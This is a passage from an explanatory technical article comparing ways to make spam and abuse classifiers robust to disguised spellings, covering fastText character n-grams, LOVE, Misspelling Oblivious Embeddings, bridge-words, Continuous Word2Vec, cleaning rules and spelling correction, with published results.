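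They tested both on six standard language tasks, against an adversary who could make one edit inside every word. Even "the movie was miserable" has more than 431 million such variants, but the variants of a sentence usually produce only a few different sequences of codes, so a program can check them all. With the second grouping, 71.3% of answers stayed correct under every allowed combination of typos. A corrector like Pruthi and colleagues' reached 35.3%, but it was tested with only a limited search for harmful typos, so its true worst case is probably lower.

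On text without typos, however, the codes lowered BERT's average accuracy from 86.2% to 76.1%. The guarantee also covers only one edit per word, with the first and last characters unchanged. It doesn't cover "@a$h", which changes two characters, including the first. The method ignores context, although Jones and colleagues think a later version could use it.

### How the mistakes differ

A wrong correction can be worse than a poor vector, because the classifier gives the wrong word as much weight as a correct one. In the earlier spam example, a vector with a similarity of 0.48 to "cash" kept about half of the word's evidence on a logarithmic scale. Correcting the misspelling to "cash" would keep all of that evidence, but correcting it to "ash" may keep none. An adversary who can see which messages get through can look for a spelling that the corrector gets wrong in most sentences and use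 it repeatedly. Skip-gram would learn a better vector from the repeated use, but a fixed corrector would keep making the same mistake.

Deliberate misspellings that form real words defeat both Gong and colleagues' program and skip-gram. When "lime" replaces "like" in "like and share", the program doesn't check it because "lime" is in the dictionary. Pruthi and colleagues' network could in principle restore "like", because it predicts every word from the sentence, including correctly spelled ones. But this also allowed it to alter correctly spelled names.

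Normalisation can also erase meaning that the writer put into the spelling, such as the emphasis in "noooothing". Skip-gram vectors can partly preserve this meaning, and recording what the cleaner changed can also keep some of it. Shill and Nandi mention a detector of AI-written text that uses the difference between the original and the cleaned text as evidence.

### Using both together

Cleaning rules work best for invisible characters and regularly spaced letters, and context-based vectors for slang and disguises that many people use. A spelling corrector is most useful for new or rare misspellings that differ from the original word by a letter or two.

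Bhalerao and colleagues applied their two rules both before training their vectors and before classification, so every "l.i.k.e" in the training text counts as an example of "like". But cleaning the training text too thoroughly removes the disguised words that the system could learn from. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, reports that cleaning the training text had this effect, while cleaning only the incoming text was an effective defence.

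Cleaning only the incoming text can make a message harder to classify if the context-based vectors were learned from uncleaned text. For example, skip-gram may have learned a good vector for "@a$h" from uncleaned ads. If the cleaner then turns "@a$h" into "aash" in a new message, the filter finds no vector for "aash" and cannot use the word.

A builder could avoid this by first removing only invisible characters and regular separators, in the training text and in new messages. The filter would then look up each word as written and use its vector if the training text contained enough examples of it. Otherwise, it would replace look-alike symbols and accept the result only if it was an ordinary word. The corrector would handle the remaining words. An unfamiliar "@a$h", for example, would reach it as "aash", which is one edit from "cash", "dash" and "ash", and the neighbouring words could help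 it choose between them.

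## Character n-grams: vectors built from letters

fastText, a free program from Facebook, is the main alternative to learning word vectors from context alone. It builds each word's vector from its *character n-grams*, the strings of n consecutive characters inside the word, so it can use the resemblance between "cassh" and "cash", which skip-gram cannot. It handles light misspellings well but helps little with "@a$h", and it can give unrelated words similar vectors because they share letters.

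### How fastText scores a pair of words

Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, kept skip-gram's training task and changed how a word gets its vector. fastText puts a marker at each end of the word, so "cash" becomes `<cash>`, and then lists every string of three to six characters in the result:

- three characters: `<ca`, `cas`, `ash`, `sh>`
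- four characters: `<cas`, `cash`, `ash>`
- five characters: `<cash`, `cash>`
- six characters: `<cash>`

The markers distinguish the word "her" from the same letters inside "where". fastText also includes the whole word as one of its strings. For "cash" this is the six-character string already on the list, but a longer word gets an extra vector for the whole word.

Each string has a vector. If g₁ to gₘ are the vectors of the m strings in a word, and u is the context vector of a neighbouring word, then

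word vector: v = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ

score: v · u = g₁ · u + g₂ · u + … + gₘ · u

Training then works as in skip-gram. Because the word vector is a sum, a step on "deposit cash" moves each of the ten string vectors by the amount skip-gram would move the single vector of "cash". The vector of `cas` also moves when the program trains on "cashier" or "castle", so it comes to reflect the contexts of every word that contains `cas`.

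*Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (2017) gives a later version of the formula, which adds the word's own vector to the average of its n-gram vectors rather than to their sum. Averaging gives a long word's own vector more weight relative to its many n-grams.

### A vector for a new spelling

When somebody writes "cassh" for the first time, fastText adds up the vectors of its 14 character n-grams. Four of these also occur in "cash": `<ca`, `cas`, `sh>` and `<cas`. Every "cash" in the training text helped train those four vectors, so the new spelling starts with some of what the program learned about the old one.

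A rough calculation shows how much the shared strings contribute. Suppose that all string vectors have the same length and point in unrelated directions. Each shared string then adds the same amount to the dot product of the two words, and the length of each word's vector grows with the square root of its number of strings. This gives

cosine similarity = shared strings / √(strings in first word × strings in second word)

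For "cash" and "cassh" the result is 4 / √(10 × 14) = 0.34. Real similarities may well be higher, because training gives related vectors to strings from the same words, but the estimate is good enough for comparing spellings. The counts below exclude the extra whole-word vector that longer words have.

| Spelling | Strings in total | Shared with "cash" | Estimated similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| cashew | 18 | 6 | 0.45 |
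| freecash | 26 | 6 | 0.37 |
| cassh | 14 | 4 | 0.34 |
| c@sh | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| cahs | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| @a$h | 10 | 0 | 0.00 |

One symbol in the middle of a short word breaks nearly every string, so "c@sh" keeps only `sh>`. Swapping two letters breaks just as many, and "cahs" keeps only `<ca`. Longer words keep a larger share of their strings. For example, "depos1t" keeps 10 of the 22 in "deposit". These counts fit the similarities that Nguyen and Grieve measured, where fastText clearly beat skip-gram on dropped g's but not on omitted vowels. "Goin" keeps 6 of the 14 strings in "going", while "grl" keeps 1 of the 10 in "girl".

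This method handles run-together words well. Bhalerao and colleagues' cleaning rule turns "f r e e c a s h" into "freecash", which is probably too rare to have a skip-gram vector, but fastText can still use the six strings that "freecash" shares with "cash".

"@a$h" and "cash" have no string of three or more characters in common, so their letters don't link them. fastText still produces a vector for "@a$h", which can be misleading. To save memory, the program assigns all strings to 2 million numbered slots, and strings in the same slot share a vector. An unfamiliar string such as "@a$" gets its slot's vector, which may be random and untrained or trained on an unrelated string. Because every spelling gets a vector, coverage is always 100% and doesn't measure the vectors' quality.

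fastText can learn a good vector for "@a$h" if the training text contains it often enough. Few other words contain `@a$` or `a$h`, so the vectors of those strings depend almost entirely on the words around "@a$h", just as its skip-gram vector would. With either program, only context can link such a heavy disguise to "cash".

The letters help most when examples are scarce. Bojanowski and colleagues trained fastText and skip-gram on Wikipedia and compared the resulting word-pair similarities with human ratings. For rare English words, the correlation was 0.47 for fastText and 0.43 for skip-gram, but skip-gram was slightly ahead on a set of common words (0.72 against 0.71). The nearest neighbours of "micromanaging" were "micromanage" and "micromanaged" in fastText, but "defang" and "internalise" in skip-gram. Even with 1% of Wikipedia, fastText reached 0.45 on the rare words, more than CBOW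 reached with all of it. This is encouraging for anyone with only a small collection of spam or advertisements to train on.

### Words that only look alike

"Cashew" ranks first in the table, above every disguised spelling. This does little harm to a common word, because training can use the word's other strings, such as `hew`, and its own vector to offset the effect of `cash`. Training makes no such correction for a word it never saw. If the surname "Cashman" is missing from the training text, a filter that has learned to count "cash" against a text may also count "Cashman" against it.

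Bojanowski and colleagues' analogy tests show a drawback of this kind in German. On questions about meaning, fastText scored 62.3% and skip-gram 66.5%. On questions about grammar, where words with similar letters are often related, fastText scored 56.4% and skip-gram 44.5%. The differences in English were in the same directions but smaller.

Longer strings produce fewer accidental matches. With strings of exactly six characters, fastText's score on the German meaning questions rose to 65%. But this setting would remove most of the benefit for short disguised words, because "cash" and "cassh" share no string of five or more characters. Anyone who changes the string length should therefore test it on both disguised words and harmless look-alikes.

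### Teaching a program to ignore typos

fastText's vectors can fail badly on misspelled text. Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek (2022), in *Imputing Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings with LOVE Makes Language Models Robust with Little Cost*, tested them on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that a classifier has to label as positive or negative. The classifier was right 82.3% of the time on clean text, 68.2% with typos in 10% of the words, and 56.7% with typos in 50%, which is not far above guessing.

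Their remedy, LOVE (short for Learning Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings), is a small neural network that predicts a word's vector from its spelling. Edizel and colleagues put known misspellings into fastText's own training, whereas LOVE works with vectors that already exist. During training, a program corrupts a known word, turning "misspelling" into "mispelling", for example. The network has to produce a vector close to the existing one for the correct word and far from the vectors of other words. If s is the cosine similarity to the right vector and s₁ to sₙ are the similarities to the wrong ones, it learns by reducing

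loss = −ln [ e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + … + e^(sₙ/τ)) ]

The constant τ, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.07, makes the loss depend mostly on the closest wrong words. If s is 0.8, a wrong word with a similarity of 0.7 contributes a term about a quarter as large as the right word's, while one with a similarity of 0.1 contributes almost nothing. The network therefore learns little from random wrong words, so they added words with similar spellings and different meanings, such as "dispelling" for "misspelling". Without these look-alikes, accuracy on clean SST-2 text fell from 81.4% to 78.6% when LOVE supplied all the vectors.

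When LOVE supplied vectors only for words missing from fastText's vocabulary, accuracy was 82.1% on clean text, 79.8% with typos in 10% of the words and 74.2% with typos in half of them. LOVE recovered about four fifths of the accuracy lost to typos at the lower rate and two thirds at the higher one.

Chen and colleagues also tested BoS, an older method that adds up n-gram vectors as fastText does, but trains them to reproduce a finished set of word vectors. With 70% of the words corrupted, BoS reached 72.6% on SST-2, close to LOVE's 73.2% and far above fastText's 60.5%. FastText's low score therefore seems to come from how it learned its n-gram vectors, or from how this test used them, rather than from adding them up.

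A simple spelling corrector beat LOVE on three of the four tasks, the exception being SST-2. It replaced each corrupted word with the most similarly spelled of 20,000 known words. But it took 380 seconds to process 10,000 words, compared with 0.9 seconds for LOVE, which matters to a platform that screens millions of messages.

The typos in these tests imitated the mistakes of scanning software. Some look like deliberate disguises, such as "1" for "l", but nobody chose them to get past a classifier. LOVE was trained on words with letters swapped, dropped, inserted or replaced by a neighbouring key. There is little reason to expect it to recognise "@a$h", because only two of its four characters are letters.

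### Counting character n-grams to detect abuse

A classifier can also do without word vectors and simply count the character n-grams in a message, as the simplest filters count words. Several groups have compared character n-gram counts with word counts on abusive language, and the character n-grams usually performed better.

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, trained a classifier to sort about 16,900 tweets into racist, sexist and neither. Its F1 score was 73.9 with character n-grams and 64.6 with word n-grams (single words and short sequences of words). Deliberate misspellings probably explain only part of this gap. The most informative strings were mostly pieces of normally spelled words, such as "xist" from "sexist" and "isla" from "Islam", which link ordinary variants like "Islam" and "Islamist". Also, nine users wrote all the racist tweets, so a classifier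 could do well by recognising their habits.

A set of Yahoo Finance comments provides better evidence because it contains nearly a million comments. Mehdad and Tetreault (2016), in *Do Characters Abuse More Than Words?*, raised F1 from 70 to 77 by replacing word n-grams with character n-grams in the same classifier. They then read the comments that the two versions classified differently and found that character n-grams helped most with disguised words, such as those that mix letters and digits. They expect a smaller advantage in communities with little moderation, where people have less reason to disguise words.

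*Abusive Language Detection in Online User Content* (Nobata, Tetreault and colleagues, 2016) used the same comments and also tested context-based vectors. F1 was 0.774 for character n-grams and 0.741 for words and word pairs, but only 0.671 for averaged word2vec vectors, even though these were trained on Yahoo comments. This is a poor result for the defence, but plain word counts also beat the averaged vectors, so much of the shortfall must come from averaging, which obscures the few words that matter. Counting methods also had an advantage in this test, because a classifier could learn many common disguised spellings directly from more than 50,000 labelled abusive comments.

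Nobata and colleagues' n-grams could include spaces. A message containing "l i k e" therefore produces strings such as "l i" and "i k", so a classifier can learn this disguise from labelled examples even though a tokenizer would split it into four words. fastText lacks this advantage because it takes n-grams only from within words.

Adding character counts to word vectors can improve a classifier. Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2018), in *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection*, started with a classifier that added up the word vectors of each tweet. On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, adding counts of character n-grams raised its F1 from 75.9 to 79.3. They then added a network that, like LOVE, predicts vectors for unseen words from their letters. It placed "w0m3n" nearest to "woman" and "women", but raised F1 only to 79.8. The network recognises only lower-case letters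 and digits, so it could not have used the symbols in "@a$h".

Some disguised words are ambiguous even when the letters are clear. Mishra and colleagues give the example of "cnt", which means "can't" in one message and a sexist slur in another. They gave their network information about the surrounding characters to help distinguish the meanings, but F1 barely changed. It rose by about 0.1 or less on two sets of Wikipedia comments and fell by 0.1 on the tweets.

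Other tests have found no clear benefit from character n-grams. In *Neural Word Decomposition Models for Abusive Language Detection*, Bodapati, Gella and colleagues (2019) trained fastText's own classifier on Wikipedia comments with and without them. For personal attacks, F1 was 93.1 with n-grams and 93.3 without; for toxic comments, it was 95.8 with n-grams and 95.6 without. The version with character n-grams also used word pairs, so the n-grams were not the only difference. The F1 score weights each class by its size, and most of the comments were harmless, so a modest gain on disguised insults would barely change it. Disguises may also be rarer on Wikipedia than on Twitter. In the data used by Mishra and colleagues, 32% of the distinct word forms in tweets were missing from an English dictionary, compared with 14% in Wikipedia comments.

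### Finding spelling variants without a list

fastText can also help a builder to discover disguises that nobody has listed. Lutgen, Plum and Purschke (2026), in *A Subword Embedding Approach for Variation Detection in Luxembourgish User Comments*, used it to find spelling variants in about 1.42 million comments on a news site. Many people who write Luxembourgish have never learned its official spelling, so the comments contain many forms of the same words.

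They trained fastText on the raw comments and grouped words by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which had to be at least 0.73, and by their overlap in character n-grams. The overlap was the number of n-grams two words share divided by the number of distinct n-grams in the two words combined. They sorted the resulting groups, about 800 in all, by hand and labelled 394 as containing spelling variation. One contained five spellings of "Zäit" ("time"): Zäit, Zeit, Zait, Zéit and Zaït.

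Other groups contained different words that look alike and occur in similar sentences, such as "dat" ("this") and "wat" ("which"), or "déi", "wéi" and "méi" ("that", "as" and "more"). One group even included both "méi" and its opposite, "manner" ("less"). A linguist can discard these groups, but a program that treated every group as one word would lose the distinctions between them.

Lutgen and colleagues removed everything that began with "@", because on social media that usually marks a username, but this would also delete disguised spellings such as "@a$h" before training. They also required each form to occur at least 10 times and to come from at least three users. The user requirement would be a sensible precaution against a single spammer's habits, but both requirements would hide new disguises. Lutgen and colleagues warn that the method misses rare variants and works less well for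 languages with standardised spelling. In English, it will therefore probably produce a list of candidates for a person to check rather than a finished dictionary.

### Which disguises each method handles

In the table, "if common" means the spelling appears often enough in the unlabelled training text to get a reliable vector, and the tokenizer keeps it whole. Counting doesn't use unlabelled text, so it depends on the labelled messages.

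| Disguise | Skip-gram | fastText | Counts of character n-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letter ("cassh") | If common | Partly, even when new | Partly, even when new |
| One change in a long word ("depos1t") | If common | Partly, even when new | Partly, even when new |
| One change in a short word ("c@sh", "cahs") | If common | Mainly if common | Mainly if in the labelled messages |
| Several symbols ("@a$h") | If common | If common | If in the labelled messages |
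| Words run together ("freecash") | If common | Partly, even when new | Partly, even when new |
| Spaces between letters ("c a s h") | No | No | If in the labelled messages and the n-grams include spaces |
| Another real word ("lime" for "like") | Only if the disguised use dominates | Only if the disguised use dominates | Only if the disguised use dominates |
| Slang with unrelated letters | If common | If common | If in the labelled messages |

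## Training vectors on spelling and context together

fastText can use the letters that "cassh" shares with "cash", but its training task never rewards it for giving the two words similar vectors. It only learns to predict neighbouring words. Three later methods add spelling to the training itself. Misspelling Oblivious Embeddings learn from pairs of misspelled and correct words, bridge-words are shortened copies of each word that help to link its spellings, and Continuous Word2Vec describes each word by its resemblance to a few hundred others.

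All three beat fastText on some tests with misspelled words. But in the comparisons most useful to someone building a filter, simpler methods did better: correcting each unknown word to the nearest known word, and cleaning the text before using ordinary fastText.

### Learning from known misspellings

Edizel and colleagues, who developed Misspelling Oblivious Embeddings (MOE) at Facebook, kept fastText's training on running text and added a second task. The program receives a misspelling m and its correct form e, and learns to tell such real pairs from false ones. If g₁ to gⱼ are the vectors of the character n-grams in m, and v is the word vector of e, then

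score(m, e) = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gⱼ) · v

spelling loss = −ln σ(score(m, e)) − ln σ(−score(m, z₁)) − … − ln σ(−score(m, z₅))

where z₁ to z₅ are five random wrong words. This looks like skip-gram's loss, but skip-gram multiplies a word vector by a neighbour's context vector, so it brings two spellings together only indirectly. The spelling loss multiplies the misspelling's vector by the word vector of the correct form, which pushes the two together directly. The score leaves out any whole-word vector that the misspelling has, so everything the program learns about the misspelling goes into its n-grams, and a new misspelling may share some of those.

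The program minimises both losses at once:

total loss = (1 − α) × fastText loss + α × (T / M) × spelling loss

T is the number of words in the training text, M is the number of pairs, and α sets the importance of spelling. When α is 0, the method is plain fastText. Edizel and colleagues used 4.3 billion words of Wikipedia and 20 million pairs, so T / M is about 216. At an α of 0.05, each pair has a weight of about 11 and each word of the text has a weight of 0.95. Without the factor T / M, the pairs would have little effect on training because the text is so much longer.

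A script generated the pairs from statistics on typing errors. Edizel and colleagues searched Facebook's query logs for queries that people had corrected by hand. If a person changed "hello worjd" to "hello world", the script recorded a "j" in place of an "l" after each of "wor", "or" and "r". It then went through each vocabulary word letter by letter, using these counts to decide what to replace, and kept most letters unchanged. A word that occurred 10,000 times in Wikipedia got 100 misspellings, the square root of its count.

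### What MOE gained and lost

On 5,910 misspellings from a real online service, MOE placed the correct word among the nearest neighbours more often than fastText did, and nearer the top of the list. Both results improved as α rose. Facebook AI's summary for general readers (2019) gives the example of "samallest". The word "smallest" is among its three nearest neighbours in MOE, but not among its six nearest in fastText.

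The results for meaning were mixed. MOE matched people's similarity ratings for a standard set of word pairs better than fastText did when the number of edits was at least a quarter of the word's length. It did worse on correct and lightly misspelled words. On a set of rare words, it did better than fastText at every level of misspelling when α was 0.05. On correctly spelled analogies, it did worse than fastText on questions about meaning, such as capitals and countries, but better on questions about grammar, such as singulars and plurals.

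Edizel and colleagues also used the vectors in a program that labels words by part of speech. When they trained it on text with 10% of the words misspelled and tested it on text with every word misspelled, its F1 score was 65.7 with fastText and 68.9 with MOE at an α of 0.05. When they trained it only on correct text, the scores on the misspelled text were 30.5 with fastText and 28.5 with MOE. The best MOE score after training only on correct text was 32.6, at an α of 0.99, but that α lowered the score on correct text from 94.3 to 90.9.

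MOE gave little help when the training text was spelled correctly, which is the condition closer to that of a filter facing misspellings absent from its labelled examples. But Edizel and colleagues did not test a text classifier, and results from labelling parts of speech may not apply to detecting spam.

### Meeting at a shortened word

*Towards Robust Word Embeddings for Noisy Texts* (Doval, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2019) uses bridge-words, which are copies of each word with one letter removed. Each copy is trained to predict the same neighbouring words as the original, so the method needs no list of misspellings. "Friend" produces "riend", "fiend", "frend", "frind", "fried" and "frien". The misspelling "freind" also produces "frend" and "frind", so those two bridge-words learn from the neighbouring words of both spellings.

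This is meant to help when the two spellings have different neighbours, for example because people who write "frnd" also write "bst" for "best". Because "frend" has to predict the neighbours of both "friend" and "freind", training should make those neighbours' context vectors more alike, which brings the two spellings closer together.

Before removing a letter, the program converts the word to lower case, strips accents and reduces consecutive repeated letters to one. "Success" and "succes" both become "suces", so they produce the same bridge-words.

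If F(w, y) is fastText's loss for predicting the neighbour y from the word w, and b₁, b₂ and so on are the bridge-words of w, the new loss is

F(w, y) + h × λ × [F(b₁, y) + F(b₂, y) + …]

λ is a weight, and h is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the program uses the bridge-words only some of the time. Both settings limit the damage from false links, such as those between "friend" and the largely unrelated words "fiend" and "fried". Of the four combinations that Doval and colleagues tried, the best was p at 0.5 and λ at 0.1, which gave bridge-words the least weight. The six bridge-words of "friend" then have an average combined weight of 6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3, compared with 1 for the word itself. Training took four times as long as fastText when p was 0.5, and 6.5 times as long when p was 1.

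A word with one replaced letter usually shares a bridge-word with the original if the tokenizer keeps the altered word whole. For example, "c@sh" and "cash" both produce "csh". This is an advantage over fastText, which finds only one shared string in those two words. "@a$h" and "cash" share no bridge-word, but "ca$h" can connect them if it also occurs in the training text, because it shares "a$h" with "@a$h" and "cah" with "cash".

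The same rule also links "cash" to "dash", "wash" and "lash", because all four words produce "ash". The program can't use the bridge-words to distinguish the other three from disguised spellings of "cash", so it has to use their contexts.

### Results on artificial and real misspellings

Doval and colleagues trained word2vec, fastText and their own method on 3.3 billion words of web pages and tweets. They created misspelled tests by replacing words with variants from two published lists of non-standard spellings, and also used unaltered tweets. The similarity figures in the table are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, and the other figures are percentages of correct answers.

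| Test | word2vec | fastText | Bridge-words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity, standard spelling | 69.1 | 72.7 | 73.1 |
| Word similarity, misspelled | 13.7 | 38.1 | 44.2 |
| Sentiment, standard spelling | 57.9 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| Sentiment, heavily misspelled | 42.8 | 47.0 | 51.1 |
| Sentiment of real tweets, 2013 set | 84.3 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Sentiment of real tweets, 2016 set | 77.4 | 76.5 | 78.4 |

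Bridge-words barely lowered scores on standard text and helped most where the misspelling was heaviest. However, word2vec scored higher than bridge-words at recognising paraphrases in heavily misspelled sentence pairs (65.5 against 56.3).

For someone building a classifier, the real tweets are more informative than the artificial misspellings. Doval and colleagues used four sets of real tweets, including the two in the table, and word2vec beat fastText on all four even though word2vec ignores the letters in a word. Bridge-words beat word2vec by only 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points. The training text contained many tweets, so word2vec had probably seen many of the misspellings often enough to learn useful vectors from context alone.

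Bridge-words do not help with words that contain extra spaces. When Doval and colleagues inserted spaces at random in sentences and measured how well the vectors captured the similarity between sentences, fastText scored 18.7 and bridge-words 17.2. When they removed spaces between words instead, both methods scored 39.2, compared with 11.0 for word2vec.

### A comparison with simple correction

In *Robust Embeddings via Distributions*, Selby, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested MOE and bridge-words on six standard language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews and recognising questions with the same meaning. They trained the classifiers on clean text and misspelled only the test text, as an adversary would. One simple alternative replaced each unknown word with the known word at the smallest edit distance, ignoring the rest of the sentence.

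The test had two versions, one with misspellings made by a program that edited letters at random and one with misspellings taken from the pairs that Edizel and colleagues had published. The table gives scores averaged over the six tasks, with the share of misspelled words in each column heading.

| Method | Clean text | Random edits, 20% | Published pairs, 20% | Random edits, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
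| fastText alone | 0.697 | 0.584 | 0.579 | 0.486 |
| Nearest known word | 0.696 | 0.638 | 0.628 | 0.574 |
| MOE | 0.685 | 0.560 | 0.591 | 0.468 |
| Bridge-words | 0.699 | 0.589 | 0.601 | 0.479 |

Correcting to the nearest word did best on all the misspelled text. MOE beat fastText on the published pairs but did slightly worse on random edits. Edizel and colleagues' script generated the published pairs to train MOE, although Selby and colleagues describe them as natural misspellings from social media. MOE had therefore probably seen many of the test misspellings. Its weaker result on random edits is a bad sign for its use against an adversary who invents new misspellings.

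Bridge-words did better than MOE on most tasks. On film reviews with 20% of the words misspelled using the published pairs, they also beat nearest-word correction, scoring 0.819 against 0.800. When half the words in the same reviews were randomly misspelled, bridge-words scored only 0.721, while nearest-word correction scored 0.794.

The test was not entirely fair to MOE. Selby and colleagues had to write their own version of the program, and they used only one value of α, 0.05. They also trained the MOE and bridge-word vectors from scratch, so differences in the training text may explain part of the gap, though probably a small part, since the scores on clean text were close.

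Nearest-word correction also has limits on real disguises. Ye and colleagues tried a similar tool, pyspellchecker, which also uses the frequency of each candidate word. It restored 73% of the human-written disguises in their collection, but that figure includes changed capitals such as "sTuPId", which are easy to undo. It restored 81% of the disguises with special characters, 54% of those with repeated letters and only 48% of those with missing letters.

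### Describing a word by the words it resembles

Continuous Word2Vec, which Bhalerao and colleagues developed to detect disguised Facebook posts, makes a larger change to skip-gram. It calculates a word's vector by comparing the word's spelling with about 385 *index words*, instead of looking the vector up in a table.

To choose the index words, a program groups the vocabulary into clusters of similar spellings and picks one word at random from each. The similarity between a word and an index word is

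similarity = length of the shorter word / edit distance

or twice the word's length if the two are identical. The edit distance here counts inserted, deleted and replaced letters, so swapping two adjacent letters counts as two edits. For example, with just three index words, "wash", "free" and "lake", the lists of similarities are as follows.

| Word | Similarity to "wash" | Similarity to "free" | Similarity to "lake" |
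|---|---|---|---|
| cash | 4 | 1 | 1.33 |
| cassh | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| dash | 4 | 1 | 1.33 |

A small neural network then learns to predict the list of a neighbouring word from the list of the current word. For a word with similarities s₁ to s₃₈₅, the finished vector is

v = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + s₃₈₅r₃₈₅

where r₁ to r₃₈₅ are vectors that the network learned, one for each index word. Context affects these 385 vectors, but the spelling alone determines how they combine into the vector of a particular word.

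One advantage is that every spelling gets a vector, even one nobody has used before. The drawback is that "cash" and "dash", which have identical lists in the table, would get the same vector however differently people used them. Skip-gram can separate such words by context.

With 385 index words, exact ties are less likely, but Bhalerao and colleagues expect "probable" and "provable" to have the same list of similarities. They suggest adding 26 artificial index words, from "aaaa" to "zzzz", so that replacing a "b" with a "v" changes the similarities.

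### How far a disguise moves the vector

Bhalerao and colleagues first checked whether their vectors reflected spelling. Across pairs of words from Facebook posts, the correlation between edit distance and cosine distance was 0.718 for their method and 0.005 for fastText. For dictionary words, the correlations were 0.772 and 0.046.

A high correlation is not clearly a good result, because a method that ignored meaning entirely could score 1 while treating "cash" and "dash" as near-equivalents. Two random words also usually share few letters, so the edit distance between them depends mostly on their lengths. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the vectors treat a word and its misspelling.

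A more useful test compared words with their disguised forms. The table gives the average cosine distance between the two, divided by the average distance between random words. A value of 0 means the disguise did not change the direction of the vector, and 1 means the disguised form was no closer to the original than a random word.

| Disguise | Words from posts: Continuous Word2Vec | Words from posts: fastText | Dictionary words: Continuous Word2Vec | Dictionary words: fastText |
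|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key | 0.015 | 0.230 | 0.110 | 0.224 |
| Swapped letters | 0.175 | 0.351 | 0.043 | 0.320 |
| Vowels repeated or deleted | 0.045 | 0.172 | 0.217 | 0.140 |
| Random spaces | 0.502 | 0.320 | 1.036 | 0.391 |

Continuous Word2Vec placed misspelled words closer to the originals than fastText did in five of the eight comparisons. fastText was closer for dictionary words with changed vowels and for words with added spaces, where the test averaged the vectors of the pieces. When a dictionary word was split, that average was as far from the original word's vector as a random word's vector was. Bhalerao and colleagues expect the same problem with punctuation inside words, because their tokenizer splits words there too.

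The evaluation did not measure the distance between a word and other real words with similar spellings. A distance of 0.015 between "like" and a misspelling of it is impressive only if "like" and "bike" are much further apart, and a method that relies so heavily on spelling may not separate the two words well.

### The engagement-bait results

Bhalerao and colleagues then tested whether a classifier could still find *engagement bait*, posts that beg for likes, shares or comments. They trained the Continuous Word2Vec vectors on 40,000 unlabelled posts, then used half of 10,000 labelled posts to train the classifier and the other half to test it. For the disguised version of the test, a program altered every word longer than two characters, choosing at random among the ten types of disguise. This is harsher than most real evasion because it disguises harmless words too.

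They reported the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random engagement-bait post above a random ordinary one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. "Rules" in the table means their two cleaning rules, one for separated letters and one for look-alike characters.

| Method | AUC, original posts | AUC, disguised posts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
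| Continuous Word2Vec with rules | 0.704 | 0.673 | 0.031 |
| BERT with rules | 0.714 | 0.649 | 0.065 |
| BERT without rules | 0.713 | 0.612 | 0.101 |
| fastText (5,000 posts) with rules | 0.763 | 0.723 | 0.040 |
| fastText (5,000 posts) without rules | 0.761 | 0.632 | 0.129 |
| fastText (10,000 posts) with rules | 0.792 | 0.751 | 0.041 |
| fastText (10,000 posts) without rules | 0.790 | 0.635 | 0.155 |
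| fastText trained partly on disguised posts, with rules | 0.787 | 0.750 | 0.037 |
| fastText trained partly on disguised posts, without rules | 0.786 | 0.649 | 0.137 |

The abstract compares a fall from 0.70 to 0.67 for Continuous Word2Vec with a fall from 0.76 to 0.64 (0.632 in the table) for methods that use character n-grams. Continuous Word2Vec looks much more robust in this comparison, but it had the help of the cleaning rules and fastText did not.

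With the same rules, fastText scored 0.751 on disguised posts, higher than Continuous Word2Vec scored on either the disguised posts (0.673) or the originals (0.704). The fastText version trained on 5,000 posts also beat Continuous Word2Vec, which had learned its vectors from eight times as many. Bhalerao and colleagues acknowledge that fastText "performs the best overall". They attribute this to fastText having more learned values, since it stores 200 for each character n-gram, while Continuous Word2Vec stores 200 for each index word.

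Continuous Word2Vec still had the smallest drop, but a platform should care more about the score after the drop, because a classifier that guessed at random would have no drop. Out of 100 pairs, each with one disguised engagement-bait post and one disguised ordinary post, fastText with the rules ranks about 75 correctly and Continuous Word2Vec about 67.

The size of the drop matters for estimating how much an adversary gains by disguising words, but even on that measure the advantage of Continuous Word2Vec is doubtful. Its drop was smaller than fastText's by about 0.01, which is no larger than the margin of error that Bhalerao and colleagues report for each of its scores. It also started from a lower score. On the original posts it scored 0.204 above guessing and lost 15% of that, while the larger fastText model scored 0.292 above guessing and lost 14%.

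Most of the protection seems to have come from the cleaning rules, which raised the larger fastText model's score on disguised posts from 0.635 to 0.751. Bhalerao and colleagues did not report results for Continuous Word2Vec without the rules, so we can't tell how much its vectors contributed. Including disguised posts in fastText's training helped a little without the rules (0.649 compared with 0.635) and not at all with them.

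BERT lost more than Continuous Word2Vec when both had the rules. But it also scored well below fastText on the original posts, which suggests that the small labelled set or the training settings did not suit it. These rows are therefore weak evidence about how language models in general handle disguised words.

### What the methods assume about future disguises

Each method relies on examples of misspellings or on an assumption about what they look like. MOE relies on examples of typing errors. People correct "worjd" when a search fails, but nobody who deliberately writes "c@sh" goes back to correct it, so search logs contain few deliberate misspellings paired with corrections. MOE does generalise to some extent. In Edizel and colleagues' tests, between 25% and 79% of the misspellings were absent from the training pairs, but many of those came from the same script as the training pairs and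 so were similar kinds of error.

A builder could train MOE on pairs such as "@a$h" and "cash", taken from moderators' reports. The model would learn to associate strings like `a$h` with "cash", which might help it recognise "ca$h" later. This training might also move the vector for "tra$h" towards the one for "cash", so the training data would need pairs for other words with the same symbols.

Bridge-words rely on disguised forms differing from the original by about one letter, or by repeated letters or accents. They also need training text that contains the disguised forms. Doval and colleagues say that their method still needs text with both standard and non-standard spellings.

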